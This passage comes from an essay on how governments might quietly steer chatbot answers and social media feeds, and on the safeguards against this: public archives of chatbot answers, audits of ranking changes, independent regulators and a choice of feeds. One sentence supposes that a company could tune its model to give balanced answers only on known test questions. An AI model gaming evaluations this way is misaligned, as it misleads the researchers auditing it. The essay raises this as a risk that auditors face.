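Outsiders can partly get round this by testing the models' answers. Researchers could ask every new version of the leading chatbots the same few hundred political questions, many times each, and keep the dated answers in a public archive. Pan and Xu did something similar once for Chinese models. People could then compare old and new answers, and a sudden change on a single subject across several companies would be strong grounds for suspicion. A government could respond by timing its request to a new model's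 release, when many answers change anyway. The company could also make sure the model gives balanced answers to the known test questions, so researchers would need to keep some of them secret.

### Audits of ranking changes

The equivalent test for a feed is to rank the same posts with the software from before and after a change. An auditor would take a sample of users, collect the posts available to each of them on one day, and score those posts with both versions. If the platform had cut the weight of a reply, for example, the flood post might slip from first place to second. One user's feed proves nothing, but if the auditor found across 10,000 users that critics of the minister had lost a third of their top places while her defenders had lost none, the platform would need to explain the difference.

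This would catch what the keyword study of TikTok could not, because the auditor could count critics and defenders separately and rank the same posts with the old and new algorithms. It would also work on a trained model such as X's, since the auditor could compare the two versions without understanding how the model works. The auditor would need access to the platform's systems. EU law lets researchers request some data, but an American law requiring such access might fail in court, as part of California's reporting law did.

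An audit can show what changed, but the reason may remain hidden. The platform could say it lowered a ranking weight because people had been provoking each other into angry replies, and this might be true. A government could ask for a series of changes, each too small to stand out, so auditors would have to compare today's ranking with last year's as well as last week's. It could also influence who does the auditing. An official who receives the results learns how the platform ranks the government's critics, and could use this to make more precise demands.

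### Independent regulators

A government could give its power over platforms to a regulator that ministers cannot instruct. The regulator could still enforce rules on illegal posts or addictive design, but a minister who disliked the coverage of a flood would have no penalty to threaten platforms with. Israel's referrals would be easier to defend if an independent reviewer, rather than the prosecutors who send them, checked each one and told the speaker afterwards.

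The American experience with bipartisan commissions is discouraging. Congress designed the FTC and FCC to be fairly independent, with members of both parties serving fixed terms. In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, although the agency's statute allows dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Ferguson and Carr shared the president's complaints and pursued them without needing instructions. The EU requires its national platform regulators to be independent, but the European Commission supervises the largest platforms itself, and its members are mostly former politicians with political aims. If a separate agency had done that work, Breton's letter would have been much less frightening.

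A determined government can get around independence by appointing loyalists, cutting the budget or changing the statute, but these steps take longer than a phone call and opponents can see them happening.

### Users' choice of feed

If people could choose among feeds by different makers, an official would have to pressure all of the makers to suppress a post everywhere. The social network Bluesky comes closest to offering this choice. Anyone can write a feed for it, and users can switch between thousands of them. If the company demoted the post about the flood in its own feed, that would not affect the other feeds, so the post would keep some of its audience and its author could compare its reach across feeds.

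However, most people keep the default feed, so a government could get most of what it wants by changing it. Choice also doesn't necessarily give people a better feed, even though it protects them from a single point of control. The experiments on X and Facebook suggest that switching to a chronological feed may not undo the algorithm's influence or reduce the number of untrustworthy posts.

A government can also act on a layer that all the feeds share. In April 2025 Bluesky hid dozens of accounts from users in Turkey at the authorities' request. It used a label that hides the accounts in its own app, but people using independent apps on the same network could still see them. Turkey could next ask Apple and Google to remove those apps from their stores in the country.
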